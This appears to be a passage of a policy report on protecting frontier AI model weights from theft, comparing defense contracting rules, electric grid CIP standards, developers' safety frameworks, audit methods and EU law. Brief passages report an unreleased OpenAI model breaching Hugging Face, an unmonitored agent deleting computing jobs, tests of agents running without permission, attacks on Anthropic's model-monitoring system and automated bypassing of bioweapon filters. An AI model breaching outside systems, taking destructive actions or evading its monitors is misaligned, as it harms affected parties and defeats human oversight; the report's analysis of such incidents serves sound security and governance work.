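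A defense contractor usually protects information that came from the government or that it produced for the government. The definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that has no such connection to an agency. The weights of a commercial model, trained at the developer's own expense, therefore normally fall outside it. Officials can't simply classify them either, because the president's order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. (Nuclear weapons design is different, since US law treats it as secret no matter who works it out.)

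Contractors can also reduce their costs by keeping all their CUI on a small separate network, because CMMC applies mainly to the systems that handle or protect it. This works well for missile drawings, but a frontier developer could pass its assessment by isolating a military customer's data this way while leaving its model weights on an unassessed commercial network.

Section 1513 would close much of this gap. If the department acquires a model that the developer also sells to the public, the weights are a covered component. The military and public copies are identical, so protecting only the military copy would be pointless. However, the developer can't isolate the copies that serve customers online. It could train a separate model for the department, but that would be expensive, and the model would probably be out of date within months.

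It is also unclear whether the department "acquires" a system when it only pays for access through an API. If it does not, a developer could sell API access to the military without bringing its weights under the rules. The rules would also not normally cover an unreleased model, even if it were the company's most capable and the one a foreign intelligence service most wanted. They would cover that model's training methods only to the extent that the developer had also used them for a model the department bought.

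If the strictest tier copied the clearance system, staffing would cause the most trouble, because many leading researchers are not US citizens. Requiring clearances for everyone who works on a model would remove some of the people who built it, and a few might take what they know to a foreign competitor. Requiring them only for the custodians of the weights would be far less disruptive, but it would do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which the researchers have to know.

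Several parts of the contractor regime could apply to AI developers with little change. A developer could report intrusions within 72 hours, have an executive certify the accuracy of its security claims, and pass its requirements on to suppliers. Government assessors could check the results. These measures don't depend on who owns the information, and they would give outsiders more assurance than a developer's own statements.

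### A developer that turns down defense work

These duties apply only to companies that sign an agreement, and a frontier developer can do without one. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. If the security terms delayed a new model by even a few weeks, turning down the contract could be cheaper.

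The department can also end the relationship. In early 2026 it moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. When the department stops buying from a developer, it loses its power to set security terms, but the developer's model weights are no less attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

Other federal contracts might fill part of the gap. A proposed rule, updated in June 2026, would extend requirements derived from SP 800-171 to CUI under all federal contracts, so a developer could not avoid them by selling only to civilian agencies. The rule would still protect the agencies' information, but not the developer's own weights.

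Crowell & Moring suggests that the Pentagon's AI requirements could become a general standard because the department buys so much. That is plausible for measures such as hardware keys for logging in, which a company would rather use everywhere than only for defense work. It is less likely for output caps or compartmentalization, which slow research. A competitor without a defense contract would have a good reason to skip those, and the developers with the weakest security would have the most to gain from avoiding defense contracts.

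The security rules for the US electric grid are mandatory for every company that owns or operates an important part of it, whether or not the government is a customer.

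## Electric grid rules as a model for AI developers

The North American grid ran on voluntary reliability rules for more than thirty years. In 1965, a blackout that began in Ontario cut off power to over 30 million people and led to the creation of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), according to *Reliability Explainer* by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC oversees the US transmission network. NERC wrote rules for running the grid safely but had no legal power to enforce them.

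On August 14, 2003, the largest blackout in the grid's history hit the northeastern United States and Canada. According to First and Faugust's *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), draft bills had proposed mandatory rules as early as 1998, but Congress acted only after the blackout. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to appoint an organization to write and enforce mandatory standards, and FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006.

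The blackout was an accident. Power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, and a software fault disabled the alarms. But the act's definition of a reliability standard included cybersecurity, so NERC could write security rules too. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008, about four and a half years after the blackout.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

NERC starts work on a standard when FERC orders one or someone requests one. A team of specialists writes the draft in open meetings, and the public can comment. Ten groups, including generators, transmission operators and large customers, then vote on it. If the draft wins a supermajority and NERC's board agrees, it goes to FERC. FERC can approve it, reject it or order changes, but can't write its own version.

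Up to the vote, this process looks much like the one ETSI used to write EN 304 223. But once FERC approves a grid standard, every company the standard covers has to follow it, including those that voted against it. Six regional bodies, supervised by NERC, audit the companies, and FERC has also run its own security audits every year since 2016. FERC can review any penalty before it takes effect.

The grid therefore shows that an industry can draft rules by consensus and still be bound by them. But companies can use the vote to delay rules they dislike. NERC's chair, Ken DeFontes, once warned that the board might have to step in if a cold-weather standard failed another ballot, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-012-1*. In January 2025, almost four years after a winter storm blacked out much of Texas, the board used its "321 authority" for such a standard, NERC announced. This authority lets the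 board act when the voters won't approve something FERC has ordered. An AI standards body would need a similar power.

An AI standards body modeled on NERC would also need outsiders to keep watching it. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) note in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that public scrutiny of NERC faded along with the memory of the Texas blackout.

### What the security standards require

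NERC's security rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Companies first rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much disabling or misusing them would harm the grid. High-impact systems include those at the control centers that coordinate whole regions. A control center that runs power plants is at least medium impact if the plants can together supply 1,500 megawatts to the same interconnected grid, according to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025).

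The rating starts with devices whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A company's billing and email systems normally aren't in that group, so the standards mostly don't apply to them.

| Version in force | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002-5.1a | Impact ratings | Rate systems high, medium or low |
| CIP-003-9 | Management | A senior manager in charge; basic rules for low-impact systems |
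| CIP-004-7 | Staff | Training; criminal record checks; prompt removal of access when someone leaves |
| CIP-005-7 | Network perimeters | Controlled entry points; multi-factor login for remote users |
| CIP-006-6 | Buildings | Controlled entry; escorts for visitors |
| CIP-007-6 | System security | A check for new security updates every 35 days; malware protection; logs |
| CIP-008-6 and CIP-009-6 | Incidents and recovery | Tested plans for responding and restoring systems |
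| CIP-010-4 | Changes and weaknesses | Approval of changes; regular vulnerability assessments |
| CIP-011-3 | Information | Protection of details that would help an attacker |
| CIP-012-2 | Links between control centers | Protection of real-time data in transit |
| CIP-013-2 | Supply chain | Security checks when buying equipment and software |

Another standard, CIP-015, takes effect in October 2028 and will require companies to monitor traffic inside their network perimeters, where an intruder might otherwise go unnoticed. Eleven of the other standards get new versions on July 1, 2028, according to Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026).

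Most of these requirements apply only to high- and medium-impact systems, but most systems are low impact, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Companies do not have to authenticate all remote users of low-impact systems until July 2029. Two members of the public told FERC that this new rule was too weak because it requires companies to detect malicious traffic but sets no deadline for responding. FERC approved it anyway and left the matter to future NERC guidance.

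For important systems, CIP is stricter than EN 304 223. It requires staff checks and physical security, and operators of high-impact systems have to review at least a sample of their logs every 15 days, which ETSI only recommends. But CIP has no general rule that two people must approve sensitive operations, no cap on outgoing data and no requirement for shielding against electromagnetic spying. FERC describes these compulsory standards as a "baseline" and runs a voluntary program for companies that want to do more.

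Some equipment can't meet the rules, such as certain satellite clocks and door control panels, and companies have had to apply for an exception to use it. Under the 2028 versions, they can decide for themselves that a system can't comply and use another safeguard. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) accepted this change but ordered NERC to set criteria, make companies report each exception and send FERC yearly totals. EN 304 223 also allows exceptions but doesn't require companies to report them to anyone outside. An AI regulator could copy FERC's approach, since developers often build unusual systems that would not fit a standard written in advance.

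### Penalties

The 2005 act capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the cap. A single violation that lasted a year could in theory cost more than $365 million. But FERC explains that a penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account any efforts to fix the problem.

Actual penalties have been much smaller. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty, a record at the time, for 127 violations of the security standards, an average of less than $80,000 per violation. It rated 13 of the violations as serious. Many had lasted a long time, and the violations included repeated failures to put physical and digital protections in place. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities.

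Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept notices of security penalties confidential to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalties have become tougher.

### How long a new rule takes

| Rule | Starting point | FERC approval | Companies must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inside networks | FERC order, January 2023 | June 2025; wider version in August 2026 | October 2028 to October 2031 |
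| Authenticating remote users of low-impact systems | NERC report, October 2022 | March 2026 | July 2029 |
| Standards that allow for virtual machines | NERC project, 2016 | March 2026 | July 2028 |

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and several can share the same hardware. Companies in other industries were using them widely long before 2016. The American Public Power Association reported that Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president for standards, said the grid's operating environment was changing faster than the standards.

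Drafting and voting account for less than half of the delay in the monitoring rule. NERC took 17 months to submit a standard after FERC's order, and FERC took another year to approve it. Utilities then got more than three years before the first deadline. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) also found that NERC had left out systems that control access to the protected network, and ordered it to add them. NERC and FERC finished that revision in about 14 months, but some utilities don't have to comply with it until October 2031, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*.

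Utilities need the time partly because their equipment is spread over many sites and they may have to schedule outages to install monitoring. A frontier developer with a few data centers could presumably move faster. But at the grid's pace, a rule that a regulator ordered in December 2026 would first bind developers in the second half of 2032.

### Audits and the intrusion at Littleton

FERC's audits in the 2025 fiscal year found that most of the companies' protections met the mandatory requirements, though some possible violations and security risks remained. Several companies had left small generators out of the capacity totals they used to rate their control centers. One company was running more than 500 small units with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, roughly the size of a large power station. A control center that is rated too low may lack many of the protections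 it needs. The audits check compliance, so they don't measure how often a state could still break in.

Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, broke into the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts in February 2023. The utility serves two towns and had few resources for security, according to Dragos (2025), the company that investigated. The intruders used a firewall flaw that had been known for a year, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* reports that the FBI warned the utility shortly before Thanksgiving. The intruders had been inside for more than 300 days by the time the utility removed them. They collected information about the equipment that runs the grid but couldn't take it over because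 the utility's networks were separated.

The CIP standards probably did not cover the systems the intruders broke into. The law excludes local distribution, which is most of what a small-town utility does, and the intruders seem to have stayed mainly on the business network. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Littleton had any systems that NERC regulated. If it did, they were probably low impact, and so exempt from the rule on checking for security updates. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well CIP works where it applies, but it does suggest that an intelligence service will look for useful information on systems the rules don't cover.

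Dragos reports that state-linked groups are still active in US utilities and that only 46 percent of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate monitoring. Dragos sells monitoring, and its customers may not be typical. No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a blackout in North America, which could mean that the standards work or that foreign governments with access are saving it for a war. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) relays Dragos' view that the Littleton intrusion was part of a Chinese effort to establish positions inside American infrastructure.

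### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The grid standards are meant to keep the power on. Stealing a copy of a model's weights doesn't interrupt anything, so a server that held them would not be covered under the 15-minute test. Even CIP-011, the standard on information, mainly protects details that could help someone attack the grid. Recovery plans help a utility restart a power plant but are much less useful against theft.

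Failures on the grid are also easier to learn from. Millions of people notice a blackout, and investigators can work out which rule was missing or ignored. The theft of a model might never be discovered, so an AI standards body could go years without learning that its standards were too weak. It would have to rely more on break-in tests and intelligence agencies.

The number of companies also affects how voting works. The CIP standards cover about 1,673 US organizations, and NERC members cast 251 votes on the latest monitoring standard, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026). If five frontier developers voted under a two-thirds rule, any two could block a standard. They are also direct competitors, so each would have reason to support rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. An AI standards body would need voters from outside these companies, such as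 cloud providers, chipmakers and independent security specialists.

The small size of the frontier AI industry is also an advantage, because a body setting rules for its developers would not have to make them affordable for small companies. NERC has to do so, as does the Pentagon with CMMC. FERC estimated that 406 of the organizations affected by the new low-impact rule were small, and that each would spend about $34,000 to comply.

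Many utilities charge prices that regulators approve, and can pass the reasonable cost of complying with standards on to their customers. Power plants that sell in competitive markets have no guarantee of recovering that cost. An AI developer would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits. Rules that covered every American developer would not put those that complied at a disadvantage to each other, but might put them all at a disadvantage to foreign companies.

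The biggest difficulty may be speed, because a developer might replace its best model several times before a standard took effect, while a power station can run for decades. Rules about results would stay useful longer than rules about particular technology. Grid regulation is moving in that direction. NERC is considering a separate, more flexible set of standards for cloud computing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). However, a rule that sets only a goal leaves more to the company's judgment, which is also the weakness of ETSI's "proportionate protections".

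### Who has proposed a similar body for AI

The think tank CEPA made an early case for this model in *A High-Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, arguing that Republicans and industry might accept a self-regulatory body more readily than a law like the one California was then considering. It pointed to a Republican-sponsored bill, supported by the industry, that would have a non-government body write cybersecurity standards for water utilities.

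The idea spread quickly in 2026, as an article in Lawfare describes. Its author proposed a federally supervised body in April, and Google published its own version in June. In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an industry-funded standards body. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. No such body seems to have been operating by early December 2026.

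Google calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It would set national safety and security standards and check that developers met them before releasing their most advanced models in the United States, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. The power to hold up a release would probably worry a developer more than a fine on the scale of Duke's. But a check at release comes too late to prevent theft of the model during training or while only employees can use it.

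Google named NERC as one model for its proposal, but most of the other proposals follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself, while FERC has to send a standard back to NERC and wait for a revision. The SEC's arrangement seems better for a fast-moving technology.

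Frontier developers already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Another Lawfare article notes that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. NERC also lacked these before 2005. Critics of self-regulation object to giving private bodies legal authority. An argument quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) describes such bodies as opaque and says they hold powers that belong to government. The *Examiner* article still suggests that a self-regulatory organization may suit AI because federal rulemaking is so slow.

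NERC itself may soon regulate some AI data centers. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered it to write standards for "computational loads" (large computing facilities that draw power from the grid) and rules for registering the companies responsible for them, both by December 31, 2026. FERC is concerned with grid reliability, so a data center could meet such standards and still protect its model weights badly.

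*Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, urged FERC to go further by offering faster grid connections to data centers that take strong security measures and can cut their power use when asked. This would give the government influence even over developers that don't need its contracts, because they all need electricity. It would work less well where a developer rents its computers, because the company asking for the connection might not control who can read the model weights.

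### Impact tiers for models

A regulator could adapt the grid's three tiers by asking how much harm a thief could do with a model or method, instead of how much harm its loss would do to the service. One possible version, using RAND's security levels, would look like this:

| Tier | On the grid | At an AI developer | Possible minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Control centers that coordinate a region | Models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or automated AI research, and the key methods behind them | SL4 and ISL4, with buildings and chips planned for SL5 |
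| Medium | Control centers for at least 1,500 megawatts of generation | Other models near the frontier, and new ones that nobody has tested yet | SL3 and ISL3 |
| Low | Most other systems | Older models no better than freely available ones | EN 304 223 plus ordinary good security |

Two details of the grid rules would carry over well to AI. A device on a protected network takes the rating of the most important system there, even if the device itself is unimportant. A researcher's computer on the same network as a high-tier model would therefore need high-tier protection, which would give the developer a reason to keep that network small. The small generators that companies forgot to count suggest a second rule. A cloud provider that hosts medium-tier models for several developers may need a high rating, because one intrusion could expose all the models.

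The thresholds would be harder to copy. Engineers can measure a power plant's output in megawatts, but a model's most dangerous abilities may become clear only after weeks of testing, and by then a thief could already have the model. The computing power used in training could serve as a temporary measure. But if the amount needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with less than a twentieth of the computing power. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly or base the final rating on tests.

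Utilities rate their own systems, and auditors can check a rating by adding up the megawatts. A developer that rated its own models would have to judge how capable they were and how much protection they needed, and auditors would find both judgments much harder to check.

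## What frontier developers promise, and how it can be checked

Frontier developers already rate their own models and choose the protection to match. They publish their rules in safety frameworks, most of which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger protection for any model that reaches one. The companies differ a good deal in how clearly they name the attackers they expect to stop.

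### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers its protections should stop, so changes in its promises are the easiest to follow. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised that a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) would stop non-state attackers and offer some defense against states. By May 2025, Anthropic's stated aim was for model weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", and it no longer covered states.

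On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also expanded the group of insiders that ASL-3 does not have to protect against. According to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

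In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The term is misleading because it includes an engineer with no talent for espionage whose job involves those systems. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop lone insiders, so ASL-3 aims lower on this point despite the matching number.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a bigger promise, to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included protecting weights from states once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. In version 3.0 (2026), security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The recommendation applies to models that could help expert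 teams make new chemical or biological weapons, and to those that could automate the work of top research teams.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument also applies to theft to some extent, since a thief who fails at one company can steal a similar model from another. It is much weaker when one company is clearly ahead. Anthropic says it would delay development if it had a significant lead and couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

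Anthropic's current goal, in a public roadmap last updated on October 19, 2026, is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", though it says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but doesn't claim that these would reach SL4. It recommends SL4 for models that can automate the work of top research teams, and it thinks its own models could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027, which could be before the improvements are finished.

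In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, was running real work in them to measure the lost productivity, and planned to run models in isolation "in the near future". It had mostly left out the physical security that would go with them. The prototypes show that researchers can work in isolation, but nobody has published a test of whether they would keep a state out.

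### OpenAI and the other developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose thresholds date from April 2025, a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the lower "High" threshold triggers security controls in three areas (biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI), and that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

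The missing responses became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its coming Astra model had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new barriers between OpenAI's research systems and the internet, designed so that breaking into one service would not be enough to get out. OpenAI built them to contain its own models, but they should also hinder a human thief. The pauses show that a frontier developer will accept expensive delays for security when it thinks the danger is immediate.

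OpenAI has not named the attackers it expects to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and restricted outgoing traffic (OpenAI, 2026). It is unclear from the list whether OpenAI thinks these measures would defeat a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence service.

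Google DeepMind made the most direct use of RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 is weak protection for a model that could help build such weapons, since RAND doesn't expect it to stop a criminal syndicate. Google addressed these recommendations to the whole field and said its own adoption might depend on what others did.

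In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to limit access to its riskiest models and protect them from hacking. For the most dangerous of these, it promised protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said in August 2025 that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its Grok model. It had described this only as an intention in a draft six months earlier, and the final document gave no evidence that it had been achieved.

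| Developer | Date | Attackers it aims to stop | What calls for more security | RAND levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | "Most attackers" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | SL4, as advice to the industry |
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | None named | High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Those matching each RAND level | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; automated AI research | SL2 to SL4, as advice to the industry |
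| Meta | February 2025 | None named | High or critical risk from cyber, chemical or biological abilities | None |
| xAI | August 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | Not tied to a capability | None |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their wording since.

### What an audit or a test can show

These are all companies' claims about themselves. Assurance is evidence, gathered by audit or test, that a claimed level of protection is real. How much assurance a check gives depends on what the checker does. For example, suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval.

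In a document audit, the auditor reads the rule, takes a sample of recorded copies and confirms that each has two names on it. A SOC 2 Type II audit, which OpenAI undergoes, is better than a check at a single point in time because it covers how controls worked over a period, usually several months. But the auditor still works from the company's records, which don't include a copy that somebody made without asking.

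In a technical test, a tester logs in with one person's account and tries to copy the file. If the system blocks the copy, the control works on that machine as configured that day, but other clusters may be configured differently.

In an adversarial exercise, testers are given a goal, such as obtaining a dummy weight file, and choose their own method. They might talk a tired employee into approving their request, or find an old server where the approval rule never applied. Success proves that a route exists, but failure shows only that this team didn't find one in the time it had.

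Repeated failures are worth more, though less than one might hope. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate per attempt that is still consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten test attacks all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the attackers' success rate is still 26 percent. To get that bound below 5 percent, a developer would need 59 failures in a row, all by teams as good as the attackers it worries about.

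### Why nobody can test against OC5

A commercial exercise with ten testers working for three months takes 30 person-months. RAND's OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people for three years takes 36,000 person-months, 1,200 times as many as the commercial exercise.

AI could shrink that gap. Anthropic compared an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters with the best human entries from a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The system matched or beat the human entries in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Getting past a filter is different from stealing weights, but much of the digital part of a break-in involves similar trial and error.

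Even with more labor, testers couldn't fully imitate a state attacker. They can't threaten an engineer's parents, tap an undersea cable or tamper with a chip at the factory, and no client could legally ask them to. They also lack the secret stock of software flaws that a leading intelligence service may hold. Nobody outside government knows how big that stock is, so a testing company couldn't say how closely its test matched a real state attack.

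A developer can get around part of this by giving testers the kind of access a state would have obtained, such as an employee's account or control of a server, and seeing how far they get. This tests the inner defenses without requiring the testers to bribe an engineer. It doesn't measure how hard that access would be to get, and it covers only the starting points that someone thought of.

### Why a clean record proves little

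Developers can often say truthfully that they know of no theft of their weights. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they would be to notice one. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that a theft has happened, and *d* the chance that the developer would have detected it. If it has detected nothing, the chance of a theft becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose *p*, the prior probability of a theft, is 30 percent. If the developer would detect 90 percent of thefts, detecting none lowers that probability to about 4 percent, but if it would detect only 20 percent, the probability falls only to about 26 percent. The lower detection rate seems more realistic against a patient state, given how long RAND says advanced intruders stay hidden.

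Anthropic's own disclosures show that a developer can have no incidents on record because it wasn't monitoring for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's contractors used models without the biological-weapons filters for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report. In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Someone who stole a file by copying it would leave no such sign, because the original would still be there.

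Neither case involved stolen weights. But a developer that cites the absence of known thefts as evidence of its security should measure how much of an attack it would detect. Adversarial exercises can measure this if the testers log all their actions and compare the log with what the security team saw. Decoys also help, and in 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights that nobody would have a legitimate reason to open.

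### Who has checked so far

Outsiders have examined frontier developers in several ways, but most of their published work concerns something other than theft by a state.

**Certificates.** OpenAI holds ISO 27001 certification as well as undergoing its SOC 2 audits. Neither requires the auditor to name an attacker.

**Outside reviews.** The evaluation group METR has had unusually good access. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, which METR (2026) reviews. METR has also criticized Anthropic's evidence publicly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on was little evidence about the overall risk. Four developers, including Google and Meta, took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked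 at whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. The closest to a security test was a three-week attack by a METR staff member on Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the staff member found several new weaknesses, only some of which had been fixed by August.

Anthropic requires outside review of a report only when it covers models that could dramatically speed up research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request a review. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the trust did not request one for the August report.

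**Government.** Published tests by government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos 5, mostly examine what a model can do. But according to Anthropic, its models for national security customers run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need clearances and work from accredited networks. Some copies of its weights are therefore protected by defenses that the government has approved. That approval doesn't extend to commercial copies of the models they are based on.

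The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, and none scored above a C+ in 2025. The index relies on public documents and a questionnaire and doesn't test developers' defenses. Estimates on RAND's scale come from people with inside knowledge. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were much further behind. That is consistent with 2026 security reviews, reported by the Financial Times, that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Readers can't inspect the evidence for either estimate.

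There is still no agreed way to audit a frontier developer's security. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked creating audit protocols seventh in importance. ETSI's TS 104 216 will cover only conformity with ETSI's own baseline, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

### What a developer can safely publish

Companies say they can't publish more about their security because attackers would read it. That's clearly true of some details. A list of unpatched flaws, or the exact size of data transfer that triggers an alarm, would help a thief much more than it would help the public.

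There is less obvious harm in a developer disclosing the class of attacker a test imitated, how many people took part and for how long, whether they reached the weights, and how many of their steps the security team noticed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called for similar disclosures in 2025: statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed, and a list of the threats a company does not expect to withstand. A developer can also wait until it has fixed a flaw before describing it.

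Anthropic publishes a list of ten controls on its weights, but in August it redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, and can't rely fully on any of them. The redactions probably hinder criminals more than states. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to every full-time employee, and its policy is to share full risk reports with regular staff, so an intelligence service would need to recruit only one employee.

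A confidential review with a public verdict avoids much of the problem. The reviewer reads everything and reports whether the redacted parts would change a reader's mind. METR did this in its four-company study, stating that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The same arrangement would work for securing model weights, but the reviewers would need to be specialists in break-ins.

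### "Protected against most attackers, but not states"

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers.

"Most attackers" needs pinning down before anyone can check it. Nearly everyone who attacks a company is an amateur or a criminal, so by headcount the claim could be true of a developer that every capable state had robbed. If the developer means attackers up to OC3, good evidence would include:

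- a statement of whether insiders are covered, and which ones
- a search by outsiders for copies of the weights that are missing from the company's inventory
- audit records showing that the main controls worked all year, with every exception listed
- several exercises at OC3 scale, with about ten experienced testers, several months and up to $1 million each, some starting from an ordinary employee's account
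- the share of the testers' steps that the security team detected, and how quickly
- repeat tests after the company fixed what the testers found
- the same evidence from any cloud company that hosts the weights

No developer has published anything close to this. Anthropic lists its controls and is open about gaps, which makes the claim believable but doesn't prove it.

A regulator can accept the admission about states without testing it, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness. The regulator should expect a government determined to steal the model to succeed. If the model would be dangerous in that government's hands, the protection is inadequate, however well the developer has done everything else. The regulator still wouldn't know whether a theft would take two weeks or two years, which matters a great deal if the model will be out of date in one year. It also couldn't take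 Anthropic's word about other companies, because Anthropic can't inspect their defenses.

A regulator would need to use such an admission carefully. If it questioned only the developer that had described its limits, the others would learn to be vague about theirs. OpenAI has not published such an admission, but that doesn't mean its weights are safer.

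## Laws and proposals that bind frontier developers

Few laws give regulators the power to act when a developer admits that its security is weak. Some require developers to protect their models but don't define how well, and others only require them to publish a plan and follow it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest security duty now in force. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is well below the amount used to train today's frontier models.

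The article doesn't mention weights, but a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the act, lists model theft among the dangers to consider and suggests securing weights and algorithms. Courts and regulators can use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals impose no duties themselves. The word "adequate" therefore leaves nearly as much to judgment as ETSI's "proportionate".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still meet Article 55 and show in some other way that it complies.

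A draft of the code from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. In the final version, each company defines its own security goal, which names the attackers it means to stop. The goal has to include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". An appendix then lists measures, many of which resemble SL3:

- a register of every device and place that holds the weights
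- encryption in storage and in transit
- background checks on people who could read or change the weights
- independent security reviews

The code lets a company replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it exempts models that are less capable than one anybody can download. Its measures concentrate on unreleased weights, so they protect algorithmic secrets only incidentally.

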